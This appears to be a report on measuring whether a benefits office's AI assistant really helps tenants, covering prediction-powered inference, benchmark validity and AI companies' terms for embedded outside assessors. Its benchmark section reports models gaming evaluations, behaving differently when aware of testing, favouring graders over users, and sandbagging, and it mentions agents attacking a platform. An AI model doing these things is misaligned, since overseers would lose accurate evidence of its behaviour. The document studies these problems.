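Each verdict counts as 1 for a success or a pass and 0 otherwise. Say the checker passes 90% of a month's conversations. In a random sample, it passes 91%, but people who follow up the same cases find that only 58% of the users succeeded. The estimate is

90% + (58% − 91%) = 57%.

The checker's figure was 33 points too high on the cases that people examined, so the office subtracts 33 points from its overall figure.

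The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary from case to case. In Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the checker's verdicts ÷ N),

where n is the size of the human sample and N is the number of other conversations with only a checker's verdict. Take n = 200 and N = 10,000. Among the 200, suppose there are 70 false passes and 4 users who succeeded although the checker failed their conversations. The variance of the differences is then 74/200 − 0.33² ≈ 0.26, and the margin comes to about 7.1 points. True success probably lies between 50% and 64%, which is enough to refute any claim of 90%.

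However, the 200 human verdicts on their own would have given 58% with a margin of 6.8 points. Adding 10,000 automated verdicts made the estimate slightly less precise, because this checker says so little about whether users succeed. *PPI++* (2023), an improved version of the method, addresses this weakness by choosing a number λ that sets how much weight the checker gets:

estimate = human average + λ × (checker's average on all cases − checker's average on the sample)

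The office ignores the checker when λ = 0 and uses the original method when λ = 1. The best value here is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 57.6% with a margin of 6.7 points, barely better than ignoring the checker.

A more accurate checker would reduce the number of follow-ups needed. Suppose the office replaces the transcript reader with a program that tests whether a complete claim arrived, and the program disagrees with the human verdict in only 10% of cases, equally often in each direction. The same 200 follow-ups then give a margin of about 4.5 points, which would otherwise take more than 460 follow-ups. So the method helps an office more if its checker already tracks the outcome, and a bad checker can't replace people no matter how many conversations it reads.

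The calculation is only as good as its assumptions:

- The 200 cases and the other 10,000 must come from the same population. If the office invites 400 people and only 200 reply, 58% of whom succeeded, the rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 29% to 79%, depending on what happened to those who didn't reply.
- The checker must be independent of the sample. If its developers adjust it until it agrees with those 200 human verdicts, the correction will look too small.
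- The human verdicts must be right, which is one reason to look up the final decision on each claim instead of asking someone to judge the transcript.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases where the two populations differ, but only for certain kinds of difference.

A correction also stops being valid when the assistant changes. Before the tuning, the checker's pass rate was 34 points above the true success rate. Subtracting the same 34 points from the new pass rate of 98% would give a success rate of 64%, but the true rate was 55.4%. The office would have announced an eight-point improvement that never happened, and using a statistical method would have made the claim look well founded.

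### Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Some evidence suggests that AI benchmarks can fall short of this. Chatbots' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how well members of the public did when using the chatbots, and project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

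Alignment benchmarks test whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay rather than a study, Cotra (2026) argues that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game these benchmarks. Cotra also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, outsiders can confirm that a company ran its tests correctly without learning much about the risk.

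Experiments give some support to the worry about gaming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, and that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) progresses, they can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions. The second effect is close to what happened at the benefits office, except that the developers there did the tuning by hand. An office that used the checker's verdicts as the reward in training might get the same result without anyone intending it.

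A model can also perform worse on purpose when it detects a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI has given some outside testers access to models' written reasoning so they could spot it (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025).

Even a valid test of the model may leave out much of what matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to evaluations that examine only the finished model shortly before release, partly because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. The rent payment likewise depends on the upload page and the caseworkers as much as on the assistant. Following up real claims covers all three, and it gives the assistant less opportunity to behave differently when tested, because there is no separate test to recognise.

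Benchmarks are still useful because they can rule out bad versions of an assistant with little effort before anyone relies on them. A version that gets the income limit wrong in a test will very likely get it wrong for tenants.

### Keeping the measure honest

The office can withhold some of its checks from the developers. If the assistant passes 98% of the cases the developers know about but only 85% of similar cases they have never seen, they have probably tuned it to the known ones. But withheld checks of the same kind will miss the same failures as the checker. For example, the new version would also pass a hidden test that looks for the full list of documents. The office should therefore withhold different kinds of check, such as a trial claim that someone has to complete from start to finish, and replace any case that leaks.

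It should also retest after every change, including changes it didn't make. The company that supplies the model may update it, the city may raise the income limit, or someone may redesign the upload page. Repeating 200 interviews each time would be impractical, so a reasonable compromise is to rerun the automated checks after every change, hold ten observed sessions after a large one, and draw a new random sample every few months.

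Complaints can reveal problems between samples if people can complain without going through the assistant. A tenant whose screen reader can't operate the chat window needs a phone number or a counter. The number of complaints is a poor measure of success, because many people who fail just give up, and a better complaints line may raise the number while the service improves. But a single complaint can still show where to look. The office should reproduce each reported fault and add it to the withheld checks, so that it can't return unnoticed in a later version.

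All of these safeguards fail if the people responsible for the assistant can drop an unwelcome result. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution much more truthfully when the plants neither chose nor paid them. The office's evaluators should have the same independence and be free to publish their results.

### How AI companies treat outside assessors

The largest AI companies have recently let outside assessors into their offices. These assessors study whether models deceive or escape control and how much AI is speeding up research. None of their announced work measures whether members of the public get the help they came for, but their contracts are the most detailed recent examples of what an AI developer will let an outsider see and say.

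In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its own results. The technology journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

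A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower and varies by assessor. Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models and some internal evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it.

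| Term | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Talking to employees | Encouraged | Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential or non-public information |
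| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Commenting on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Assessors may explain how they affected the conclusions |

OpenAI also has some control over what assessors can report from conversations with its employees. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

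OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access in September, after the company's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Critics say OpenAI has fallen short of that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx says conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

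The new terms improve on OpenAI's old ones. Contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only models. It can also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

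Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use. But it also lets a developer tune the model to the finding, so an assessor should publish the original result next to any retest.

The right to publish may be of little use if the evidence has to stay secret. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the categories for redaction it had announced three weeks earlier. Either this assessment had different terms or the categories are broader in practice than they sound.

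A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who heads its UK and Ireland business, declined on 4 December to provide the full report or the missing information, arguing that disclosure could help other developers speed up. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the serious finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

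Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR has also disagreed with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a statement that a company with a veto might have blocked.

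Anthropic's terms look better than OpenAI's on both access and publication, but both companies chose their own assessors. METR is funded by donations, which removes one kind of pressure, but it relies on the companies for access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, so even an assessor that never softens a finding has a reason to choose its disputes carefully.

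The benefits office could do better than either company. The city's auditor could choose the evaluator and pay a fixed fee from the auditor's budget, under a contract that lets the evaluator publish everything except tenants' personal details. Anthropic fears that openness would help its competitors, but a benefits office has no competitors, and another city that copied its assistant would gain from knowing how often tenants failed to get their rent paid.
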